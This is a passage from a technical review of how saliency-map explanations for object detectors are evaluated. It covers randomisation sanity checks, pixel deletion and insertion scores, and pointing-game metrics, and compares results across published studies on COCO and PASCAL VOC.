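For a chain, the two detectors' maps differed substantially. For a drink carton, the map from the detector trained on random labels showed patches where the other map was sharper. For other detections, the maps differed only in texture and in the size of their values. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that none of the four methods failed the label test on this detector.

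### Checking the conclusions against the results

The paper contradicts itself on the weight test. According to the results section, all the methods pass for all the detectors, but according to the captions and the conclusion, Faster R-CNN fails. The conclusion also describes SSD's maps as insensitive to randomisation, although they scored 5 out of 7.

One problem is that meeting one of the six criteria is enough to pass, and every combination of method and detector met the one about the range of values. That criterion is very easy to meet, because random weights almost always change the size of the gradients. Viewers wouldn't notice the change, since the team rescales each map to its own range before displaying it. A map could therefore look exactly the same after randomisation and still pass.

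The label test has the same weakness. In the three pairs of maps shown for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the peak values differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. This is a real difference between the two detectors, but it doesn't show that the methods highlight different pixels for each one.

It is also unclear what a correct map should look like in this test. The detector can't learn what a chain looks like from random class labels, but it can still learn where objects are from boxes that remain near them. A map that highlights the chain could therefore be correct for both detectors.

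The conclusion also credits EfficientDet-D0 alone with passing both tests, but the paper reports label-test results only for SSD.

Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that how well a map explains a detection depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The scores for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD fit this claim, since all four methods tie on each detector. Faster R-CNN fits it less well, because changing the method can move its score from 1 to 5. With integrated gradients, Faster R-CNN scores the same as SSD.

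EfficientDet-D0's lack of ReLU units is also a simpler explanation for two of its perfect scores than better interpretability. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only at those units. As the team points out, without them it behaves much like plain gradients, which had already passed the tests on classifiers. The comparison therefore can't show that guided backpropagation works better on newer detectors.

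The second criterion rests on the team's expectation that a trained detector's map will stay on the detected object, provided that the detector performs adequately and has not been misled by context. But a detector can perform well and still use context. Suppose that, for detected skis, the trained detector's map highlights the ski poles and the randomised detector's map highlights only the skis. The map has changed completely, yet the randomised detector's map would lose a mark because it highlights the skis.

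The narrower findings are better supported. Guided-backpropagation maps for this version of Faster R-CNN keep a checkerboard pattern that doesn't depend on training, so a user shouldn't read meaning into it. Three detectors are too few to show that newer detectors are easier to explain, and these three also differ in many ways besides age.

### When both models should highlight the same object

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the image contains little else to highlight. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because it determines the label. A map that highlights the digit may therefore be correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this explains some of the failures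 that Adebayo and colleagues found. They add that the same problem could affect ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

They express the argument as a causal diagram. The model and the image both affect the map. The task, meaning the images together with their labels, affects the model through training and also determines which images the experimenter tests. Two maps may therefore match because of the task, even if the saliency method does respond to the model. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between maps over several tasks:

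effect for image x = sum over tasks t of [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a model with random weights, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. If t can only be the dataset's usual task, the formula reduces to the original test.

They call the problem confounding, which is debatable, because Adebayo and colleagues held the image fixed while they changed the model. In the diagram, fixing the image already blocks the indirect path from the model through the task and the image to the map. The argument works better as a warning that a small difference on one task does not imply a small difference on every task.

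Their experiments support that warning. In one, they removed the bottom half from about half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. A whole digit can belong to this task or to the usual one, so the formula includes both tasks. Guided backpropagation's maps for trained and random networks had been almost the same on the usual task, but they differed clearly on the new one.

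In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.

Their closest test to a crowded photograph placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboon. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to classify that picture and ignore the other. The trained network was about 77% accurate. In the examples shown, its maps highlighted only the relevant picture, while maps from a random network highlighted both. This held for guided backpropagation as well as plain gradients.

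These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned. They don't show that it responds as strongly as plain gradients do, since Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and designed the tasks to separate the two models. Because both methods pass the revised test, Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

### Crowded scenes and large objects

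COCO suits the weight test better than MNIST does. A typical COCO scene contains several kinds of object, so it resembles the paired pictures more than the single digit. If the trained detector's map for one dog highlights only that dog, and the randomised detector's map also highlights the car, the bench and a second dog, the difference is easy to see. An unchanged map of such a scene is therefore stronger evidence against the saliency method than an unchanged map of a lone digit.

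Detectors weaken that advantage because each output is tied to a position in the image. In a convolutional detector, an output near the left dog typically depends most on nearby pixels, even with random weights. A randomised detector's map may therefore centre on the dog because of the output's position. Position does not determine the whole map, since the map from a randomised SSD for a detected person also highlighted other things. But even a faithful method is likely to produce some overlap.

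G-CAME would be especially prone to this on YOLOX, because its Gaussian mask for a given output stays centred on the same cell when the weights change. The map would keep its compact shape around the same point unless the weighted feature maps inside the mask changed greatly.

Most PASCAL VOC images contain a single category, and the objects are often large. In the 1,401 validation images that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the boxes for the predicted class covered 44.4% of the image on average, and in 817 images they covered more than 35%. A uniform map would put 44% of its saliency inside a box of average size. Maps from trained and random models are therefore likely to overlap on many VOC images, even if the saliency method responds to the weights. Testing small objects in VOC's busier scenes would reduce this overlap.

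### How noise and offsets distort the comparison

The choice of similarity measure can determine which method appears to pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise achieves nearly the best possible result on SSIM. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of zero on average. If each map has a variance of 0.05 in a patch and the constant C₂ is 0.0009, the second part of the SSIM formula is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.01. The maps therefore score as almost completely different, as the test requires, even though neither contains any information about the model.

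Noisy methods therefore have an advantage. Gradients in ReLU networks already resemble noise, which helps explain why plain gradients did so well. EfficientDet-D0's guided-backpropagation maps were also noisy, and its high scores may partly reflect how little stable structure those maps had.

Binder and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet images to compare the weight test with one that blurs highly ranked image regions. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients when they randomised the model, but better when they blurred regions. Tests that remove pixels have problems, which the next section examines, but they at least measure something about the trained model.

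Randomising only the layers nearest the output may also leave much of the model's behaviour intact. The untouched earlier layers still respond more strongly to some regions than to others, and the strongly active regions will usually continue to dominate the map. If one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues calculate that, with random weights, the weaker group's contribution will exceed a positive contribution from the stronger group in at most about 6% of cases.

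Some networks also have skip connections, which copy information past a layer. When the team randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a classifier with such connections, the scores for its 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also stay similar, because the model has not changed much.

Cosine similarity can make very different maps look alike, which is the opposite of the problem SSIM has with noise. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation. But the top tenth of its patches, which a viewer would notice most, overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

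RISE, the forerunner of D-RISE, also had a cosine similarity close to 1 in that study, probably because its raw sums are positive even for irrelevant pixels. In the earlier two-region D-RISE example, A and B had raw sums of 1.7 and 1.0. If randomising the detector swapped those values, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps would be 0.87. Swapping the corrected values of 0.8 and 0.1 would give a similarity of only 0.25.

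Masking methods can also pass this kind of test because the randomised model has stopped responding to the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, gave constant maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on which regions were visible. The study assigns constant maps a similarity of 0 by convention, which is a perfect result. D-RISE might pass just as easily if a randomised detector no longer returned anything like the original detection.

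### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test. One, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging the maps for about 50 slightly altered copies of an image before comparing the trained and randomised models. Gradient methods did worse on this version, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

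Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The score is based on the idea that a random model should give a less informative map. Suppose 90% of a map's pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, so its entropy is 0.325. If the split is even after randomisation, the entropy rises to 0.693. The score is this increase divided by the original entropy, or about 1.13.

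Entropy does not depend on where the values are in the map, which is a serious drawback for detectors. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the dog to the sky without changing its values, the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on object size, so scores from VOC and COCO may not be comparable.

Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from the original test. In some settings, however, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and another method ranked slightly below random maps. The team also measured how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, where 1 is ideal. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement.

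The maps from every method Binder and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all the methods passed a yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only in this form, without ranking the methods that pass.

Some methods still clearly fail these tests. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifying layer of a network for brain scans and compared the maps from before and after for 60 images. The correlation between the two sets of maps was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM and 0.330 for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM uses only the activity of an earlier layer, so changing the final layer cannot affect its maps, and they can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

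When the team also randomised deeper layers, the gradient-based methods became hard to tell apart, because results varied more between random draws than between those methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends several randomisation runs because two maps may resemble each other by chance.

Researchers still use the test widely, but they run it in different ways, so scores from separate studies are not comparable. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it to check that maps resembling edge detection depend on the model. After complete randomisation, the regions selected in 100 ImageNet images had an average IoU of only 0.042 with the original regions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers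 of a classifier, and one method's pixel ranking hardly changes, with a correlation of about 1.00.

### What a pass rules out

A saliency method can explain what a detector learned only if its maps depend on the weights for at least some models and images. A single map that stays the same after randomisation is weaker evidence against a method than maps that never change, because the image may contain only one thing to highlight or the randomisation may have left the model's behaviour largely intact.

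Even a very unfaithful method can pass the weight test. Suppose a faithful method ranks every pixel correctly, and a second method reverses its rankings so that the least important pixels come first. Reversing the maps from both the trained and randomised models leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged, so the two methods get identical results on the test.

Researchers can also modify a method until it passes the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a change that uses the gradients for all the classes instead of just the chosen one. Two methods that the tests had cast doubt on passed after this change. The new maps may well be better, but passing the tests is not enough to show that.

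If the saliency map for a detection of skis passes one of these tests, it is less likely that the map is merely tracing edges in the photograph. Passing doesn't show whether the detector used the skis, the poles or the snow. To find that out, an experimenter has to keep the trained detector unchanged and change the photograph.

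## Tests that remove or restore pixels

If a saliency map for a detection of skis ranks the poles highest, covering the poles should weaken the detection more than covering an equal area of snow. Deletion and insertion scores test such predictions by changing the image without changing the trained detector.

### How the scores work

In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the detector after each step. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues adapted both tests from image classifiers to detectors. At each step they record D-RISE's similarity score, which measures how well the best candidate in the altered image matches the original detection. The deletion or insertion score is the area under the curve of these similarity scores.

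Here is a short example with five steps:

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity during deletion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity during insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area for each step is its width times the average of the similarities at its two ends. The first deletion step contributes 0.2 × (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.15, and all five add up to 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.26. The insertion curve has an area of 0.76. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, so some studies also report an overall score, insertion minus deletion, which is 0.50 here.

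The scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gives the poles 0.99 and the skis 0.01 gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

The two scores can rank the same maps differently. If a detector needs two cues together, removing either one ruins the detection, so a map can get a good deletion score by finding just one of them, but it must find both to get a good insertion score. Yamauchi and colleagues saw this with a DETR detector that they had trained to rely on an artificial marker as well as on the object. For 50 detections of aeroplanes, D-RISE had a better deletion score than their own method, VX-CODE (0.014 against 0.034), but a much worse insertion score (0.680 against 0.891). In their example, D-RISE's map highlighted only the marker. If either cue were enough by itself, a map that found only one would do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

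A major strength of these tests is that nobody has to specify in advance where the evidence should be. Unlike a score based on an object's outline, a deletion test does not assume that the detector uses only the object. If a tap outside the sink's bounding box helps the detector find the sink, removing the tap lowers the similarity, so a map that highlights the tap gets a better score.

### Results on COCO

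Petsiuk and colleagues tested saliency maps for every detection, including incorrect detections, that YOLOv3 made in COCO's 2017 validation images. D-RISE scored 0.0440 on deletion and 0.5622 on insertion. Plain gradients scored 0.0464 and 0.4561, so D-RISE was clearly better on insertion but about the same on deletion. The comparison gives D-RISE an advantage, because the gradient maps explained only the class probability, while the tests also measure the box and the objectness.

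The table adds results from 2025 and 2026:

| Method | Detector | Detections scored | Insertion | Deletion | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | YOLOv3 | all | 0.405 | 0.076 | 0.329 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Plain gradients | YOLOv3 | all | 0.456 | 0.046 | 0.410 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| D-RISE | YOLOv3 | all | 0.562 | 0.044 | 0.518 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| D-RISE | DETR | 1,000 with a class score above 0.7 | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.690 | Yamauchi and colleagues |
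| VX-CODE, three patches at a time | DETR | 1,000 with a class score above 0.7 | 0.909 | 0.052 | 0.857 | Yamauchi and colleagues |
| D-RISE | Grounding DINO | correct only | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.401 | *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* |
| VPS, 100 regions | Grounding DINO | correct only | 0.546 | 0.038 | 0.508 | *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* |
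| PhaseWin, 100 regions | Grounding DINO | correct only | 0.514 | 0.041 | 0.473 | *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* |
| D-RISE | DETR | correct only | 0.177 | 0.773 | −0.596 | Xiang and colleagues |
| EIVE | DETR | correct only | 0.229 | 0.730 | −0.501 | Xiang and colleagues |

The last two rows track the class confidence alone. Xiang and colleagues plot separate curves for the IoU.

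Grounding DINO is a detector that takes the names of the objects to find as text. VPS (Visual Precision Search) is a greedy search like VX-CODE's, but it adds irregular regions of the image instead of square patches. PhaseWin is a faster version of VPS. At the start of each phase, it tests all the remaining regions and keeps the best one. It discards regions that helped far less than the best, sets those in between aside for a later phase, and searches closely among the most promising. The phase may end early if the gains drop sharply.

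The PhaseWin paper says that the method keeps over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computation. Its figures for correct COCO detections fall slightly short. With 50 regions, PhaseWin reaches 92% of VPS's insertion score using 21% as many detector runs, and with 100 regions it reaches 94% using 28%. On another model, Florence-2, it keeps 99% of the insertion score but needs 86% as many runs.

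EIVE's results are better than one might expect from a method that uses only attention weights, since a detection may not depend on a position with a high weight. Xiang and colleagues tested it on five DETR-type detectors. It had the best insertion score for class confidence on three of them and for IoU on all five. It had the best deletion score for class confidence only on DETR.

### Why scores from different studies don't match

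D-RISE appears twice in the table with DETR on COCO. Its insertion score is 0.839 in one study and 0.177 in the other, and its deletion score is 0.149 in one and 0.773 in the other. These gaps are far larger than those between methods within either study. Yamauchi and colleagues compare each altered image with the detector's original output, while Xiang and colleagues use the annotated object as the target. The studies also track different quantities and use different numbers of masks. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gaps.

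A similar mismatch for VPS on Grounding DINO is easier to explain. Yamauchi and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.946 and a deletion score of 0.300 for 100 COCO detections, compared with 0.546 and 0.038 in the table. Their similarity score compares class probabilities by cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between the probabilities. If a candidate's probability for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and its other probabilities shrink by the same factor, the cosine similarity is still 1, even though a confidence threshold would discard the candidate. The PhaseWin paper tracks the confidence itself, which falls in this case. Using cosine similarity would therefore tend to raise both scores, as it apparently does here.

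The deletion score also depends on the number of steps. In the five-step example, the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while the first 20% of the pixels are removed. If the similarity were also measured at 10% and had already reached 0.5, the score would drop from 0.26 to 0.235 with no change to the map. This 0.025 drop is about ten times the difference between D-RISE and plain gradients on YOLOv3. Using the same steps for every method makes a comparison fairer, but an extra measurement would not change every method's score by the same amount.

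### Masked images are unlike photographs

COCO's training images are ordinary photographs, and a photograph with a fifth of its pixels blacked out looks very different. When the similarity falls, the detector may have lost evidence it was using, or the unfamiliar black area may have disrupted its output. The detector can also respond to the sharp edges of a black patch. Retraining the detector on masked images would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different detector, which might rely on different pixels.

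This problem could explain why plain gradients come so close to D-RISE on deletion. Gradient maps are speckled, so removing their top pixels scatters black dots over a wide area. The dots may spoil an object's texture even if no single removed pixel mattered much. Restoring the same pixels to a black image shows the detector very little, which would fit the gradients' weaker insertion score. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, has the worst deletion score of the three.

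Removing scattered pixels at random would help test this explanation. If that ruined the detection almost as quickly, we could learn little about the map from a low deletion score. Poolpol and colleagues included a random order for comparison in their study of MRI classifiers, but the main results tables for D-RISE, VX-CODE, PhaseWin and EIVE compare saliency methods only with each other.

The tester must also choose what replaces the removed pixels. Black pixels hide a white dog well but change a black cat in a dark room much less. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps rough shapes and colours, which may be enough for the detector to recognise a large object. Yamauchi and colleagues compared the two fills for VX-CODE and found nearly identical curves, which suggests that the choice matters little for a method that removes whole patches. They did not compare the fills for other methods,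 so blurring could still change VX-CODE's lead over methods with speckled maps.

### Neighbouring objects of the same class

The similarity score uses the best match among all the candidates, so another object can keep it high after the original detection has gone. For example, two people may stand so close together that their boxes have an IoU of 0.4. After the first person is removed, the candidate for the second still has the right class and an IoU of 0.4 with the target, so the similarity is about 0.4 if the score has no objectness term.

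This can penalise a faithful map. Say that each person covers 20% of the image and that the detection of the first depends on that person alone. A map that ranks the first person highest and the second lowest gives similarities of 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.42. If the map ranked the second person straight after the first, the similarities would be 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the score would improve to 0.18, even though the second person had no effect on the detection. This is more likely in COCO's crowded scenes than in PASCAL VOC's simpler ones.

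The effect of leftover boxes is clearest when the score ignores the class, because any candidate that overlaps the target can then keep the score up. Yamauchi and colleagues tested a version that measured only box overlap, again with 1,000 DETR detections on COCO. D-RISE's deletion score was 0.397, up from 0.149 in the main test, and VX-CODE's was 0.238, up from about 0.05.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* proposes D-Deletion, a modified score that also accounts for location and is meant for scenes with several objects of one class. The researchers tested it with YOLOv8 detectors on two sets of images from robot workplaces. The 96 images in one set each contain at most one person and one robot gripper, so only the other set, from a battery assembly area, could show whether the modification helps.

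### Methods that search for a high score

VX-CODE picks whichever patch most increases the similarity score, and the insertion test then measures how fast that same score rises. PhaseWin's stated goal is to maximise the area under the insertion curve. These methods find small parts of an image that are enough for the detection, but their high insertion scores mainly show that the search worked and are weak evidence that the maps are more faithful in any other sense. D-RISE has a milder form of the same advantage, since it uses the similarity score to weight its masks.

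VX-CODE's overall score of 0.857 also combines results from two different maps, so it doesn't describe either map on its own. Yamauchi and colleagues build one map by adding patches and use it for the insertion test, then build another by removing patches and use it for the deletion test. Grad-CAM, D-RISE and the other methods in the comparison are scored on both tests with a single map.

Even a direct search doesn't always get the highest score. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the best version of VX-CODE had an insertion score of 0.850, while SSGrad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that takes position into account, scored 0.890. This may be partly because the greedy search tends to start badly.

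Yamauchi and colleagues also compared VX-CODE with estimated Shapley values, which measure each patch's average effect over many possible orders of adding patches. VX-CODE did better on both tests for 100 DETR detections. The Shapley values may still be accurate, because the tests score the order in which patches are added or removed, and ranking patches by average effect may not give the best order. For example, two patches that show the same wheel may both have high averages, though the second adds almost nothing once the first is visible.

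### Whether the scores are reliable

A score can be a poor guide even if its average seems to favor one method clearly, because the best method may change from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) proposed checking for this with techniques from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a correct answer to compare with. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the approach to two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG11.

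They used 10,000 mosaics that another team had built from ImageNet, each with two pictures of a target class and two of other classes. One of the scores they calculated, precision, is the share of a map's positive saliency that falls on the two target pictures. They treated each mosaic as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and measured how far the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

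An alpha of 1 means that every mosaic ranks the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For precision, ResNet50's alpha was 0.71, so the mosaics disagreed 29% as much as random rankings would. It rose to 0.88 on an easier set of tabby cats and sports cars. VGG11's alpha stayed below 0.6 on every set. Fresz and colleagues could calculate further scores for the four saliency methods that also produce negative values, and the alphas for these scores on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85.

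They also checked whether different saliency methods did poorly on the same mosaics. Most rank correlations were below 0.8, and the only clear pattern was that some methods failed together on mosaics of two similar dog breeds. Different scores also usually ranked the methods differently.

These figures describe classifiers and mosaic scores, so they can't be applied to deletion and insertion scores for detectors. The same check would be easy to run on detectors, treating each detection as a judge. A reliable score could still be invalid. Fresz and colleagues note that a map highlighting a single pixel could get a perfect result on their own scores but give the user no information.

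A method can score better on average without reliably giving the better map for a particular detection. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies between detections with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 1,000 detections, the standard error is about 0.008, so A's lead is probably real. With 100, it rises to 0.025, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Even if the lead is real, A gives the better map for only about 53% of detections if the differences follow a normal distribution, which is little help to someone trying to explain one particular error. The PhaseWin paper reports that its results varied by less than 2% over five random seeds, but this measures randomness in the search, not whether the ranking of methods holds from one detection to the next.

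### Which detections the studies score

The tests don't need annotations of where the evidence lies, but researchers often use annotations to choose which detections to test. Xiang and colleagues score a detection only if it has the right class and both its confidence and its IoU with the annotated box are above 0.5. This rule would exclude a good detection of a dog that no annotator marked, as well as most of the errors that people might want a saliency map to explain.

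*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* shows how much this choice matters by scoring three groups of COCO objects separately. With Grounding DINO, D-RISE's insertion score was 0.441 for correct detections, 0.217 for misclassified objects and 0.154 for missed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the target is the annotated box and class, which the detector doesn't output for misclassified or missed objects even when given the whole image. The ranking of methods can also change between groups. VPS with 100 regions beat PhaseWin on correctly detected and misclassified objects, but PhaseWin was slightly ahead on missed ones, at 0.216 against 0.210.

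In 44% of the missed cases, the detector made a correct detection when given only part of the image, chosen using PhaseWin's map. The rest of the image may have been interfering with the evidence. But the search tries many partial images for each object and favours those that support the annotated answer, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

Object size also affects the scores. Suppose a detection's similarity equals the share of the object that is visible, and a map ranks all of the object's pixels first. If the object covers 5% of the image, the deletion score is 0.025 and the insertion score is 0.975. An equally good map scores 0.22 and 0.78 if the object covers 44%, the average for the PASCAL VOC images that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used. With three patches at a time, VX-CODE's insertion score for DETR is 0.838 on VOC and 0.909 on COCO. Larger objects in VOC may be part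 of the reason, but the two datasets also required separately trained detectors.

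## Scores that compare maps with annotated boxes and outlines

The pointing game and the energy pointing game are the two usual scores for checking whether a saliency map falls on the annotated object. They need only the map and the annotated box or outline, with no extra runs of the detector, whereas deletion and insertion tests run it many times for every map. Many studies report both kinds of score.

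### The two scores

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced the pointing game for image classifiers in 2016. The experimenter picks a class that is present in the photograph, makes a map for it, and finds the map's highest pixel. If that pixel lies on an annotated object of the class, it counts as a hit. The score for each class is:

pointing score = hits / (hits + misses)

The overall score is the average over classes. For a detector, the map's highest-valued pixel should fall on the particular object detected, because a map for the person on the left is no use if it peaks on the person on the right.

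The original rules also extend each annotated region by 15 pixels on every side, so that methods with very coarse maps can compete. This turns a 20-by-20-pixel box into a 50-by-50-pixel target. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a stricter version that checks all the pixels needed to make up a given share of the map's saliency, not just the one with the highest value.

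Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced the energy pointing game, in which "energy" simply means total saliency:

energy score = saliency inside the annotated box / saliency in the whole image

The pointing and energy scores can rank the same method very differently. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared eight kinds of map for DETR, D-RISE had a pointing score of 0.889, behind only the two versions of their own method, VX-CODE. Its energy score was 0.130, the lowest of the eight. D-RISE's raw sums give every pixel some credit, so a large background adds up to most of the total.

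A pointing score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The 2016 paper includes one that always points at the centre of the photograph, and it scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC's 2007 test images and 27.7% on COCO. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network's layers, scored 68.1% on VOC with one of the classifiers, below the baseline. The best scores were 85.1% on VOC and 53.8% on COCO.

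Much of a typical VOC score therefore comes from large, central objects. On a harder set of VOC images, where the chosen class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present, the centre baseline fell to 42.6%. Large objects also make it hard to tell methods apart. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined maps from layers of different resolution, the pointing score rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects in their tests but by only 1 point for the largest.

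### What a high score assumes

Both scores treat the annotated object as the right answer. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that this assumes the model uses the object and not its context. Suppose a detector finds skis mainly by looking at the poles, which lie outside the skis' box. A faithful map might have its peak and 70% of its saliency on the poles. It would miss in the pointing game and have an energy score of at most 0.3. A map that wrongly put all its saliency on the skis would get a perfect score on both.

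In the 2016 paper, the map for "sink" highlighted a tap and the map for "skis" highlighted the poles. The paper lists both as failures, although it also notes that taps and sinks often appear together. If the classifier had learned to treat a tap as evidence of a sink, the scoring rule wrongly penalized a correct map.

Petsiuk and colleagues later found the same two cues in detectors and treated them as discoveries about what the detectors had learned. To look for such patterns across COCO, they cropped the D-RISE maps for each class, resized them to match, and averaged them. The average map for sinks was bright above the sink, where the tap usually is. They realised only after seeing this that COCO's annotations don't count the tap as part of the sink. If the annotators had drawn one box around both, the same maps would have scored better, with no change to the detector.

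*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), a study of classifiers, accepts this objection and adds that maps that peak outside the box may be the most informative. It still defends the game as a rough check, arguing that if existing methods get high scores, this is a sign that classifiers base their decisions largely on the objects themselves.

That argument is reasonable for classifiers. They usually learn from class labels alone, so if a map highlights a small dog in the corner of a photograph, the dog probably affected the result. A footnote in the paper adds the condition that neither the model nor the saliency method should have learned from annotated positions. Detectors don't meet this condition, because they train on annotated boxes and also predict boxes. A saliency method can use the predicted box to put its map on the object, regardless of what evidence the detector used to find it.

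### How a dot can score 100%

Without examining the network, anyone could draw a map that is blank except for one bright pixel at the centre of the predicted box. This map would still get a perfect pointing score on correct detections, which follows from geometry alone.

Suppose the annotated box misses the centre of the predicted box. Then on at least one axis, horizontal or vertical, the annotated interval lies entirely to one side of the predicted interval's midpoint. It can cover at most half of the predicted interval on that axis, so the two boxes share at most half of the predicted box's area. The area they cover together is at least as large as the predicted box, which gives:

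IoU = shared area / combined area ≤ shared area / predicted area ≤ 0.5

If the IoU is above 0.5, the centre of the predicted box must lie inside the annotated box. The usual PASCAL VOC rule for a correct detection requires this overlap, so a map with a single dot at the centre of the predicted box scores a hit on every correct detection. It also gets an energy score of 100%, because all of its saliency is in that one pixel.

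A map that paints the whole predicted box in one colour also scores well. Its energy score is the area shared by the predicted and annotated boxes, divided by the area of the predicted box. The IoU divides the same shared area by the combined area of both boxes, which is at least as large, so the energy score can't be lower than the IoU. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, the energy score is 0.8 and the IoU is 0.67.

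These guarantees don't hold for outlines, since the centre of a box around a doughnut may fall in the hole. They also don't hold for detections with an IoU of 0.5 or less. Comparing a published score with the dot or the painted box therefore requires knowing which detections the researchers scored.

### High pointing scores with low pixel-removal scores

In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) compared three saliency methods on both kinds of score in what they call a toy experiment. They used 2,000 masks for each D-CLOSE or D-RISE map. The last column of the table is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

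| Dataset | Detector | Method | Pointing score | Energy score | Overall pixel-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 87.86% | 35.45% | 0.881 |
| COCO | YOLOX | G-CAME | 94.31% | 67.16% | 0.644 |
| COCO | YOLOX | D-RISE | 86.55% | 18.47% | 0.769 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 88.49% | 36.13% | 0.863 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 96.13% | 70.11% | 0.549 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | D-RISE | 84.12% | 20.74% | 0.715 |
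| PASCAL VOC | YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 81.48% | 29.23% | 0.676 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOX | G-CAME | 93.96% | 58.39% | 0.329 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOX | D-RISE | 79.01% | 28.11% | 0.672 |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 82.94% | 31.84% | 0.655 |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 95.13% | 57.84% | 0.250 |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | D-RISE | 80.11% | 29.94% | 0.577 |

In all four settings, G-CAME has the best pointing and energy scores but the worst pixel-removal score. D-CLOSE always has the best pixel-removal score, so a user would choose a different method depending on which kind of test they used.

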